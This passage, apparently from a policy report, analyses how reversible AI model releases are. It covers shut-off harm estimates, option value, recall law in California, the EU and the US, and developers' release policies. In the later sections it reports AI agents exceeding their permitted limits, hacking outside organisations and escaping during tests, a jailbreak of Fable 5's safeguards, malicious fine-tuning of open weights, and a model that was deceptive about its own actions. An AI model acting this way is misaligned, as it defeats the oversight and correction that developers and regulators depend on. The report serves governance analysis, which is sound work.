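If 30% of use runs on copies that the developer can't reach, 24,000 irreversible actions a day continue after the shut-off. Within 17 days, those copies take as many irreversible actions as the whole service took before the shut-off. Nobody can know *t* before release, so the developer should report the daily figure instead of choosing an end date.

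Growth in use raises the estimate. If use starts at 10 million calls a day and doubles every week, the total before shut-off is about 523,000 instead of 403,000.

### What the estimate leaves out

Most of the 403,000 irreversible actions would not be mistakes. In the retailer's test, 12 of 20,000 calls (0.06%) were both irreversible and wrong, which implies about 30,000 such actions before the shut-off. But a fault that the tests missed could make that rate much higher, so the developer should calculate both the total number of irreversible actions and the number that would be wrong. The total is a rough upper limit on the number of irreversible mistakes, unless the fault also makes the agent act more often.

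The estimate also covers only one fault. Engineers who run online services account for how often faults occur, and Google Cloud advises them to estimate the time to detect a failure, the time to repair it, the time between failures, and the effect on users. A developer that expects two such faults a year would double the 403,000. With online services, though, users' trouble mostly ends with the repair.

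The formula leaves out dependent systems and switching costs because they measure the damage from withdrawing the model, not the damage from the fault. The developer has to compare the two. Suppose 1,000 firms would each have to spend $43,100 to move to another model, as the retailer did, for a total of $43.1 million. The fault makes 2% of irreversible actions wrong, and at $50 each, these mistakes cost people $80,000 a day. A shut-off would prevent 70% of that, or $56,000 a day, so it would take more than two years to save as much as it cost. The developer would do better to block the faulty feature. If the fault made half of the irreversible actions wrong, the shut-off would pay for itself in about a month.

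Costs like these can also delay the decision, which lengthens *T*. If the developer would lose customers in a shut-off but does not bear the harm to people who received wrong emails, it has a reason to wait even when a shut-off would be better overall.

### Option value

A release decision also has to weigh possible harm against the benefits if nothing goes wrong. Economists developed a way to do this in the 1970s for decisions about nature conservation. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) found that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues keeping a choice open when one of the alternatives is irreversible.

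The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that someone could clear for farming. The value of the farmland is known, but the forest's value could turn out to be high or low. Clearing the forest later is worth 140 in either case, while keeping it is worth 320 if its value is high and 60 if its value is low.

Suppose high and low values are equally likely, and clearing the forest today is worth 200. Keeping it forever is worth 190 on average, so a simple comparison favours clearing it. But an owner who waits to learn the forest's value can keep it if the value is high and clear it if low, which is worth (320 + 140) ÷ 2 = 230. The extra 30 over clearing today is the value of keeping the choice open.

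A developer can keep its choice open by making a release reversible. Suppose a release has an 80% chance of being worth +100 and a 20% chance of being worth −300. If it is irreversible, its expected value is:

*0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20*

If the developer can withdraw the model and cut the loss to 50, the value becomes:

*0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70*

Reversibility is therefore worth up to 50. A figure like −50 might come from the harm estimate. Suppose the fault in the earlier example would otherwise run for 30 days and cause 2.4 million irreversible actions. Stopping it after five days and an hour limits the total to 403,000, or about 17%, and 17% of 300 is about 50. This assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of actions, which would be wrong if a single action could be catastrophic.

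If 30% of use continued on unreachable copies for the rest of the 30 days, the total would be about a million actions. The loss would then be about 125, and reversibility would be worth only about 35. The loss also needs to include any harm the withdrawal does to customers.

The value of reversibility depends on noticing the fault:

*Value of reversibility = chance of a bad outcome × chance of noticing it × loss avoided*

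If the developer always notices, the gain is 0.2 × 1 × 250 = 50. If it notices only half the time, the gain falls to 25, and if it never notices, even a perfect shut-off system is worth nothing. *Information and the concept of option value* shows more generally that option value can't exceed the value of the information in the decision. A developer that pays 10 to keep a fallback ready must notice more than 20% of bad outcomes to come out ahead.

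Reversibility also makes a decision less sensitive to errors in the estimated chance of a bad outcome. The irreversible release loses money on average if that chance is above 25%, so an estimate of 20% leaves little room for error. The reversible release breaks even at about 67%, if the developer always notices the fault. This may be the best reason to value reversibility, since nobody can precisely estimate the chance of an unknown fault.

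### Releasing now or waiting

A developer can also keep its choice open by delaying the release to run more tests. Suppose that a delay reduces the benefits of a good release from 100 to 90, but that the tests always reveal whether the model is faulty. The developer then releases the model only if it is good, for an expected value of 0.8 × 90 = 72. The gain from waiting depends on how reversible the release would be.

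| If the release goes badly | Value of releasing now | Gain from waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer can do nothing | 20 | 52 |
| It cuts the loss to 50, but notices only half the time | 45 | 27 |
| It cuts the loss to 50 and always notices | 70 | 2 |

This matches a finding about investment in general. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1996) shows that the option to pull out later raises the incentive to invest now, and the option to expand later reduces it. A developer that can withdraw a model has more reason to release it, and one that can add users later has more reason to start small. But a developer that overestimates its ability to notice faults will release too early. If it believes it is in the last row of the table when it is in the middle one, it will estimate the gain from waiting as 2 when it is actually 27.

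The literature uses the term "quasi-option value" for two different quantities. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. In the first row of the table, waiting without learning would be worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 = 12, so the quasi-option value is 72 − 12 = 60. The OECD's formula compares waiting with the best choice available today, which gives 72 − 20 = 52. Traeger treats this second quantity as a separate concept, from the economists Dixit and Pindyck. Waiting is the better choice here under both definitions, but it is a mistake to count the 60 against releasing now and also count the 12 as a reason to release. Traeger's rule is to go ahead only if the project's ordinary value, here 20, exceeds the sum of the two, 72.

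The argument for waiting has limits. The OECD points out that a delay is useful only if it can resolve the uncertainty, and some faults appear only when many people use a model. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. In the OECD's example of climate policy, acting early may waste money that can't be recovered, but acting late allows irreversible warming. Similarly, delaying a model that finds security holes in hospital software could leave patients exposed. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

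A small release can reveal faults that tests miss. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, compares deploying a system, waiting, and paying a limited cost for a pilot. In the model, only a pilot teaches the firm how the technology works in its own organisation without committing it to full deployment. The same reasoning supports the capped trial on the developer's own servers suggested earlier. Suppose the cap is 1% of the expected users, which limits the loss from a fault to 3. If the pilot reveals a fault half the time and the developer then publishes the weights irreversibly, the plan is worth:

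*0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 303) ≈ 41*

This is about twice the value of publishing the weights immediately, even with a pilot that misses half the faults.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also cites a warning that a decision made in stages is not always a real option. A real option requires a credible right to act later, a limit on the loss, and a real choice at the later stage. A hosted pilot can meet all three conditions, but a promise to "withdraw" a model with downloadable weights fails the first.

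There isn't much evidence on how large option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. In a survey of only 158 people about water quality in an Iowa lake, however, respondents' reluctance to commit before learning more was worth over 75% of what they would pay on average. The Costa Rica result suggests that a developer deciding on a release shouldn't neglect the basic estimates of harm and benefit in order to calculate option value.

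### Option value and AI releases

*Real Option AI*, a November 2025 paper, applies this kind of reasoning to the timing of AI releases. In its model, a firm can make either a patch, such as a small fix, which is cheap and easy to reverse, or a pivot, such as a new base model, which is expensive and harder to reverse. The firm waits until its technical position and reputation reach one of two thresholds, then makes the matching change. Just before a large change, it briefly stops publishing performance and safety results.

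The paper's main result on reversibility concerns debt. If a firm in debt defaults, whoever takes it over may have to pay to change its course. As long as the firm runs efficiently until then, the debt reduces its total value by at most the present value of the cost of changing the least reversible decision:

*Loss from debt ≤ expected value of e^(−discount rate × years until default) × largest switching cost*

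For example, if undoing a patch costs nothing, redoing a pivot costs $50 million, default comes in five years and the discount rate is 10%, the loss is at most about $30 million. Making the pivot easier to undo lowers this limit, but improving the patches doesn't change it.

This is a narrower idea of reversibility than a release decision needs. In the model, welfare is the firm's value plus the benefits to buyers, so it leaves out harm to anyone else, such as a person whose private data an agent leaked.

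The paper would calculate the composite score described earlier from signs in firms' release notes, changelogs and documentation, such as the share of changelog entries about separate safety filters. It would use the score to test a prediction that debt doesn't affect when highly reversible firms release patches. If debt clearly affected when these firms released patches, that would count against the theory.

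The paper's results are mathematical proofs, and it leaves collecting the data and running the tests to later work. It doesn't say how much weight each sign should get, and some of the signs are ambiguous. A firm that often writes "rolled back" may be good at undoing mistakes or may make a lot of them. The paper warns that certifying a firm's reversibility is useful only if the certificate reflects practical tests, such as timing a rollback. The drills described earlier would provide such a test.

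### A score or a profile

The composite score in *Real Option AI* could hide a serious weakness, because the paper's theory depends on the least reversible decision. A firm that can undo every patch within minutes but can't go back from a new base model could get a high score and still face the largest possible loss.

The same problem affects a score for a whole release. Suppose a developer rates two models from 0 to 10 on each of the six measures, where 10 is the easiest to undo.

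| Measure | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversal time on the developer's own service | 7 | 9 |
| Copies out of reach | 8 | 0 |
| Dependent systems | 7 | 9 |
| Switching cost | 7 | 9 |
| Speed of uptake | 6 | 8 |
| Irreversible actions | 7 | 9 |
| Average | 7.0 | 7.3 |

The open-weight model gets the better average although nobody can withdraw it. Counting the rating for copies twice reverses the order, giving the hosted model 7.1 and the open-weight model 6.3, so the ranking depends on someone's choice of weights. Using the lowest rating instead of the average gives 6 and 0, which reflects the fact that the open-weight model can't be withdrawn. But the lowest rating can mislead too, because an open-weight model that transcribes a minority language would also get 0, however harmless it is.

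A profile reports each measure separately, in its own units, with a range and the evidence behind it. For the hypothetical model with 10 million calls a day, it would list a shut-off time of one hour, measured in drills, a detection time of perhaps one to 20 days, estimated from past incidents, and 30% of use on copies out of reach. A reader could then see that a better shut-off system wouldn't help with the copies.

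The profile also shows that detection time is the weakest estimate. If detection takes between one and 20 days, the harm before shut-off ranges from about 83,000 to 1.6 million irreversible actions. The single figure of 403,000 does not show that range, almost all of which comes from detection time. The developer would therefore learn more from testing its monitoring than from timing the switch again.

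A board or regulator with dozens of models to review may want a single score because it is easier to compare across releases. It could use the score to decide which profiles to read first, as long as it also gives priority to any model with a very low rating on one measure. The profile should also include the harm estimate, alongside a description of the worst single action the model could take, because 400,000 mistaken discount emails and 400,000 deleted medical records would give the same total.

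## Shutdown and recall powers in law

A developer can take all these measurements voluntarily. Whether it has to depends on the law, which could use three separate tools:

- A **shutdown duty** obliges a developer to be able to switch its model off.
- A **recall power** lets an authority order a model off the market.
- A **measurement duty** would oblige a developer to work out, or tell a regulator, how hard a withdrawal would be.

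The legal power to order a shutdown or recall is separate from the technical ability to carry it out. A developer could have an effective off switch that no authority can order it to use, and an authority could order the recall of an open-weight model when nobody is able to carry out the order.

### The "full shutdown" clause in SB 1047

The clearest example of a shutdown duty is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which passed in August but was vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom the next month. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". That meant being able to stop the training, the model and all its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them.

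The bill did not define "control", so its reach would have depended on where copies of the model were.

| Where the model is | Would a full shutdown have covered it? |
| --- | --- |
| The developer's own servers | Yes |
| Cloud partners' servers | Probably, if the contract let the developer order a stop |
| Licensed copies on customers' machines | Probably not, unless the developer could disable them remotely |
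| Public downloads | No |
| Stolen copies | No, but the developer had to report a theft that raised the risk of critical harm within 72 hours |

Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some fine-tuned copies. Anyone who spent over $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model, with their own shutdown duty. Under the literal wording, a copy fine-tuned with fewer operations counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million. That would have excluded nearly all fine-tuned copies, so the wording may have been a drafting error.

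Critics objected that a shutdown duty would discourage open-weight releases, because developers cannot switch off copies they have given away. Limiting the duty to models the developer controls largely answers this objection but weakens the duty, since a developer that published its weights could have complied by switching off its own servers while thousands of other copies kept running. The bill separately addressed that danger by banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

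The bill also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down everything a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. This could have stopped some copies that the original developer couldn't reach, but only those of very large customers. A cluster fell under the rule if it could perform 10^20 operations a second, a speed at which 10^26 operations take about 12 days. Someone who rents a few machines to run a downloaded model uses far less computing power.

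A shutdown can also do harm, for example if a power company or a hospital depends on the model. SB 1047 required developers, when enacting a shutdown, to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. That is late to start identifying the customers who depend on the model, but the bill did not require developers to do so before release.

The bill required developers' published safety plans to describe in detail the conditions under which they would order a full shutdown. An earlier draft let a developer go without the ability to shut down its model once it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability. The final version dropped this exemption, which was an improvement because developers most need to be able to shut a model down when it has faults that their tests missed.

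A developer could have complied with the bill without knowing how long its own shutdown would take. The bill set no time limit for "promptly" and did not mention drills, although outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The fine of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute applied only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer merely lacked a working switch, the Attorney General's main remedy would have been a court order.

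### What later state laws kept

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act, as amended) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed laws on the most capable AI models. The law firm note *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes them as sharing a core template. According to LegiScan's summary of the Illinois bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, publish a report before deploying a new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents.

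These duties resemble parts of SB 1047, but all three states seem to have left out its shutdown requirement, which appears neither among the duties that LegiScan lists nor in the law firms' comparisons of the states. Illinois did bring back outside audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must hire an independent auditor annually, which no other state requires. The auditor checks compliance with the law, so without a shutdown duty the audit need not test whether a developer can shut its model down.

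The states do set deadlines for reporting incidents. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists 72 hours for Illinois and New York and 15 days for California. Illinois shortens its limit to 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. A developer that takes five days to notice a fault can therefore report on the eighth day and still be on time, without having switched anything off.

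Incident reports could still gradually help fill the gap in evidence on detection times if states asked each developer when the first sign appeared, when it decided to act and when it shut the system off. Illinois may also speed up detection a little. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* reports that the state's emergency management agency must set up a way for both the public and developers to report incidents.

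### Withdrawal, recall and the stop button in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives authorities the power to remove AI systems from the market. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "withdrawal" narrowly, as a measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. It defines a recall as a measure that aims to get a system back from the organisations already using it, take it out of service or disable it. The recall definition also appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, which includes the 2026 amendments.

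Suppose a software company sells the complaints agent from the earlier example to many retailers. Under an EU withdrawal, the company stops selling it to new retailers, but existing ones can keep using it. Under a recall, the company also has to disable the agent for existing customers. Taking a model's files off a download site is therefore only a withdrawal, while refusing every customer's requests to a hosted model is a recall. Both definitions require only that a measure aim at its result, so neither sets a share of copies that a provider must reach.

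The Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety parts of machines. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. This improves on SB 1047 in one way, because the safe state has to be part of the design instead of being considered during an emergency. But the button stops only one organisation's system and doesn't shut down the underlying model for everyone.

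Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the organisations that use it. National authorities can also order these steps if a system is dangerous, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. Under Article 83, they can restrict, recall or withdraw a system if the provider fails to fix a fault such as a missing registration by the deadline.

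In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028, so providers do not yet have to build a stop button into these systems.

### Recalling a general-purpose model

Models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude come under a different part of the Act, which the Commission enforces itself through its AI Office. Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026. As Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, an article on a German AI news site, sets out, the Commission can do four things:

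1. Request documents and information (Article 91).
2. Evaluate the model itself, and demand access to do so (Article 92).
3. Request measures, up to a recall (Article 93).
4. Fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (European Commission, *Article 93*). Ignoring the request can lead to a fine. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding. Providers also have procedural rights, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* traces to the EU's general law on product safety checks. That law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases. A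 recall that followed every step would therefore take weeks, so the Commission would have to rely on the exception for a fault that spreads in hours.

The Act also leaves unclear what recalling a model would involve, because it defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. A developer could comply with a recall of a hosted model by switching it off, but the Act doesn't specify how a developer would comply with a recall of an open-weight model, or whether the recall would cover other companies' fine-tunes.

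The Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent some developers questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor their models after release. It asked more than 30 others about copyright and training data.

On 11 September, after a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents had exceeded their permitted limits, a journalist asked whether the Act provided any way to respond. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely, but notes that the Commission had not publicly raised the idea over specific incidents before. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) adds that the Commission is building secure test environments to check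 the most advanced models itself.

The Commission has since moved towards a formal case but has not ordered a recall. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, writes that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, according to Euronews. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

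The main legal dispute, which bears directly on release decisions, is whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Both companies' models broke out during tests, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research or development before they go on the market, so some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover the incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but argues that they start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's unnamed sources suggest another approach, treating the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

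Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can evaluate models before release. If the lawyers are right, that power would be hard to use on a model still in the laboratory, and the Commission could demand a change only once the model was on sale and customers had begun to depend on it.

### The export-control order against Fable 5

The United States has no general power to recall an AI model, but in June 2026 it achieved something similar through export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Greenberg Traurig calls the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

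The order's exact legal basis is unclear. It came in a letter from the Commerce Department, and Anthropic says the government cited national security authorities without detailing its concern. Neither Greenberg Traurig nor *Who pulls the plug* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, names the statute or regulation behind the order. The Next Web later reported that the department dropped a licence requirement, which suggests that the order used the ordinary licensing system, in which a company needs permission to supply a controlled item. US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, which would explain why the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

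The US order was a poor fit for the problem because it restricted access by nationality, while the technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards worked for users of any nationality. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. If Anthropic had been able to check nationalities, it could have fully complied while leaving the same flaw open to every American user.

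The two sides also disagreed about how serious a fault has to be before a model comes off the market. Anthropic argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any current model, and that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. That is a strong argument against such a low threshold, but Mishcon de Reya notes that it is in tension with Anthropic's launch materials, which described the dangers of this class of model in detail. A company that advertises exceptional capabilities can't easily claim that bypassing its safeguards gives people little beyond what other models offer.

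No published standard existed to settle the question. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) criticises the government for shutting down a released model without a binding framework or a clear process. An executive order ten days earlier had set up only voluntary oversight. Anthropic had also already clashed with the government by refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Defence Secretary had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge found that the government's measures in that dispute appeared designed to punish Anthropic. This doesn't prove that the June order had the same motive, but outsiders could not tell without published criteria or evidence.

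The export-control order was much faster than the EU's procedure would be, and Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's safeguards before the model returned. But the speed also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. Mishcon de Reya stresses that the US government can withdraw a model from every foreign user at a few hours' notice, with no transition period. According to Hendrix, some allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

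A week before the order, the administration had taken the opposite position on its own systems. A national security memorandum, NSPM-11, tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. A developer with both a shutdown duty and a contract of this kind could not fully satisfy both. SB 1047's requirements would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract. A model could then be hardest to shut down in military use, where a fault might do the most damage.

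### Rules that come close to measurement

No legal provision covers all six quantities from the start, but several touch on one of them.

| Quantity | Nearest rule | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversal time | State deadlines for reporting incidents | How long detection and shut-off take |
| Copies out of reach | EU documentation on how a provider distributes its model | How many copies exist |
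| Dependent systems | EU count of registered business users | Customers' own customers, and how deeply each has built the model in |
| Switching cost | No close match | |
| Speed of uptake | EU count of registered end users | Forecasts made before release |
| Irreversible actions | EU criterion on reversible outcomes | Individual models and what their agents do |

The EU AI Act uses user counts to help decide which models pose a "systemic risk", a classification that gives their providers extra duties. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can designate other models using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the numbers of registered business users and end users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

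This figure measures a model's reach, not how hard the model would be to withdraw. Like other counts of dependents, it is weakened by giving every business customer equal weight. It may also leave out users who download open weights without registering.

Article 7 of the Act comes closer to the idea of reversibility. When the Commission considers adding a new kind of use to the high-risk list, it must weigh how easily people can correct or reverse the outcomes. It must also weigh how widely the AI is used, how autonomously it acts and how far people depend on its results. Outcomes that harm someone's health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. But the Commission applies these criteria to whole categories of use, such as sorting job applications, and developers don't have to apply them to a model before releasing it. The Act's definition of a serious incident also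 includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, but it applies only after the disruption has happened.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, lists difficulty of reversal among the characteristics that can make a risk systemic. Signatories should therefore consider this difficulty when they identify risks, but the code doesn't set a method or unit for measuring it.

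Developers must also give documentation to downstream providers, the companies that build a model into their own systems. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. Under Article 53 and Annex XII, the documentation includes the model's permitted uses, its licence, the format of its inputs and the technical means of integrating it. It doesn't have to include how much notice customers would get before a withdrawal, or which fallback the developer has tested. Like a bill of materials, it also doesn't show the developer what customers have built with the model.

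Australia has the most practical rules, though they apply only to AI systems in government. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's technical standard, agencies should plan how to roll a system back without corrupting data, and move traffic gradually between the old and new versions. They should also set up an automatic return to the last stable version after predefined critical failures, and have a person decide what to do about any others. This would remove most of the decision time for failures the agency had foreseen. A fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy would probably not trigger the rollback, because the system would appear to be working normally. The criteria are recommendations, and they don't include a target rollback time or a drill to measure how long a rollback takes.

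None of these laws requires a developer to measure, before release, how hard its model would be to withdraw. Banking law contains duties of this kind, as the next sections explain. In the EU, the Commission might be able to get some of the same information without a new law, because Article 91 lets it request whatever it needs to check that a provider is assessing and reducing systemic risks. Its first requests covered monitoring after release. The Commission could ask how long the provider's last shut-off drill took on each cloud platform, and fine the provider for a misleading answer. But a developer that had never run a drill could truthfully reply that it had no figure, and it isn't clear that this alone would break the Act.

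## What developers' release policies say about reversal

Developers can tie releases to reversibility without a law requiring it. Several publish policies on when they will release a model that could cause severe harm. The main ones are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI plays the same role for companies that sign the Code.

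In all five policies, release depends on what the model can do, how well the safeguards work, or whether the developer accepts the remaining risk. None sets a maximum shut-off time, limits the number of copies outside the developer's reach, or requires a count of dependents or a tested fallback for customers.

| Policy and version | What release depends on | Closest provision to reversal |
| --- | --- | --- |
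| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic's judgment that benefits justify the risk left after safeguards | Acting "quickly" on misuse, with no time given |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Capability thresholds, and safeguards to match | Tracks harms that are immediate or beyond repair |
| Google DeepMind, version 3, September 2025 | Capability levels, and an approved safety case for each one reached | Protects weights against theft |
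| Meta, February 2025 | How much the model would help someone cause a catastrophe | Covers harms that are immediate or beyond repair |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Whether the developer judges the systemic risks acceptable | Suggests holding back the weights at first |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable.

### Irreversible harm and irreversible releases

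Two of these policies use irreversibility to decide which dangers to watch for. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the harm it could cause meets five criteria. One is that the harm is "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning people would feel it at once or have no feasible way to repair it. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for the criteria.

This test applies to the harm, not the deployment, so it is the same for hosted and open-weight models. A model that gives slightly wrong advice in thousands of firms might not meet the criterion, because people can correct the advice, even though withdrawing the model could take months.

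OpenAI's policy requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model that reaches the "High" threshold. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models that reach the "Critical" threshold need safeguards during development too. An internal safety group advises on whether the safeguards are enough, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its recommendation.

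Anthropic uses the word "irreversible" only for sabotage by an AI system. Its policy recommends that developers show their models won't commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly more likely. Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage. This fits the earlier calculation of option value, in which the ability to withdraw a model was worth nothing if the developer never noticed the fault.

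Anthropic's policy is also less binding than it used to be. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't follow alone. It now commits to delay its most capable models in two situations:

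- It has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- All its competitors at that level can make such an argument, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

Anthropic says it may also pause in other cases. But neither commitment depends on whether it could take the model back.

Anthropic could add reversal measures without rewriting its policy. It publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and the report must describe Anthropic's safeguards and how well they work. If a report included a shut-off drill, Anthropic would then have to keep its practice in line with that description or report the change. The policy also gives one senior employee the job of reviewing major contracts, including deployment partnerships, and that employee could check how fast each cloud partner has agreed to cut off a model.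 The main weakness is that Risk Reports don't come out with each release. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after making it public, so a report a few months later would have been too late.

The EU Code covers the most topics related to reversal. It lists difficulty of reversal among the characteristics of a systemic risk and tells signatories to consider how they distribute a model and how many business and end users it has. It suggests, as one safeguard, releasing a model in stages, starting with vetted users and keeping the weights private at first. This resembles the capped trial suggested earlier, but the Code offers it only as an example and doesn't specify how long the first stage should last.

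### OpenAI's worst-case test for open weights

Developers have changed a release test at least once because the release could not be undone. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. In their model card, OpenAI acknowledged that, as is usual with open weights, attackers could fine-tune the models for harm and the company could not revoke access.

OpenAI's usual tests showed that the larger model did not reach the High threshold in any tracked category. For a hosted model that might have been enough. Because it could not take these weights back, OpenAI also tested what a capable attacker could turn the model into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which the paper calls malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could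 in two fields:

- **Biology.** They trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web.
- **Cybersecurity.** They trained it to write and run code to solve "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

The fine-tuned versions did worse than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that was itself below the High threshold in both fields. They may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but they did not substantially advance what open models could do. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

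Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 60, the ordinary model scores 40, and the best malicious version scores 65. The developer could offer the model on its own servers, where it controls fine-tuning, because the ordinary model scores below the threshold. It could not publish the weights, because the malicious version would then have to score below the threshold.

The test covers only the attacks that OpenAI's staff could carry out in 2025, but people will still have the weights when better fine-tuning methods and tools exist. A developer could allow for this by leaving a margin below the threshold. The test also compares a model with other open models, which can justify a series of small increases in danger, as the *International AI Safety Report* warned.

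OpenAI also didn't estimate how many copies would exist or whether it could reach any. It assumed it could recall none, which is sensible for a popular open-weight model.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. OpenAI confirmed that the model had not met safety standards in internal tests, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).

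PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, which check how well a model follows people's intentions, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. It was more deceptive and was not always honest with users about what it had done. Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and making it persistent enough to finish despite difficulties.

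None of the reported reasons concerned shut-off time, copies, dependents or switching costs. The model would probably have done fairly well on those measures. If OpenAI had hosted it like GPT-6 Astra, the company could have shut it off and customers could have gone back to the earlier model. A developer that treated easy withdrawal as a reason to release might have released it.

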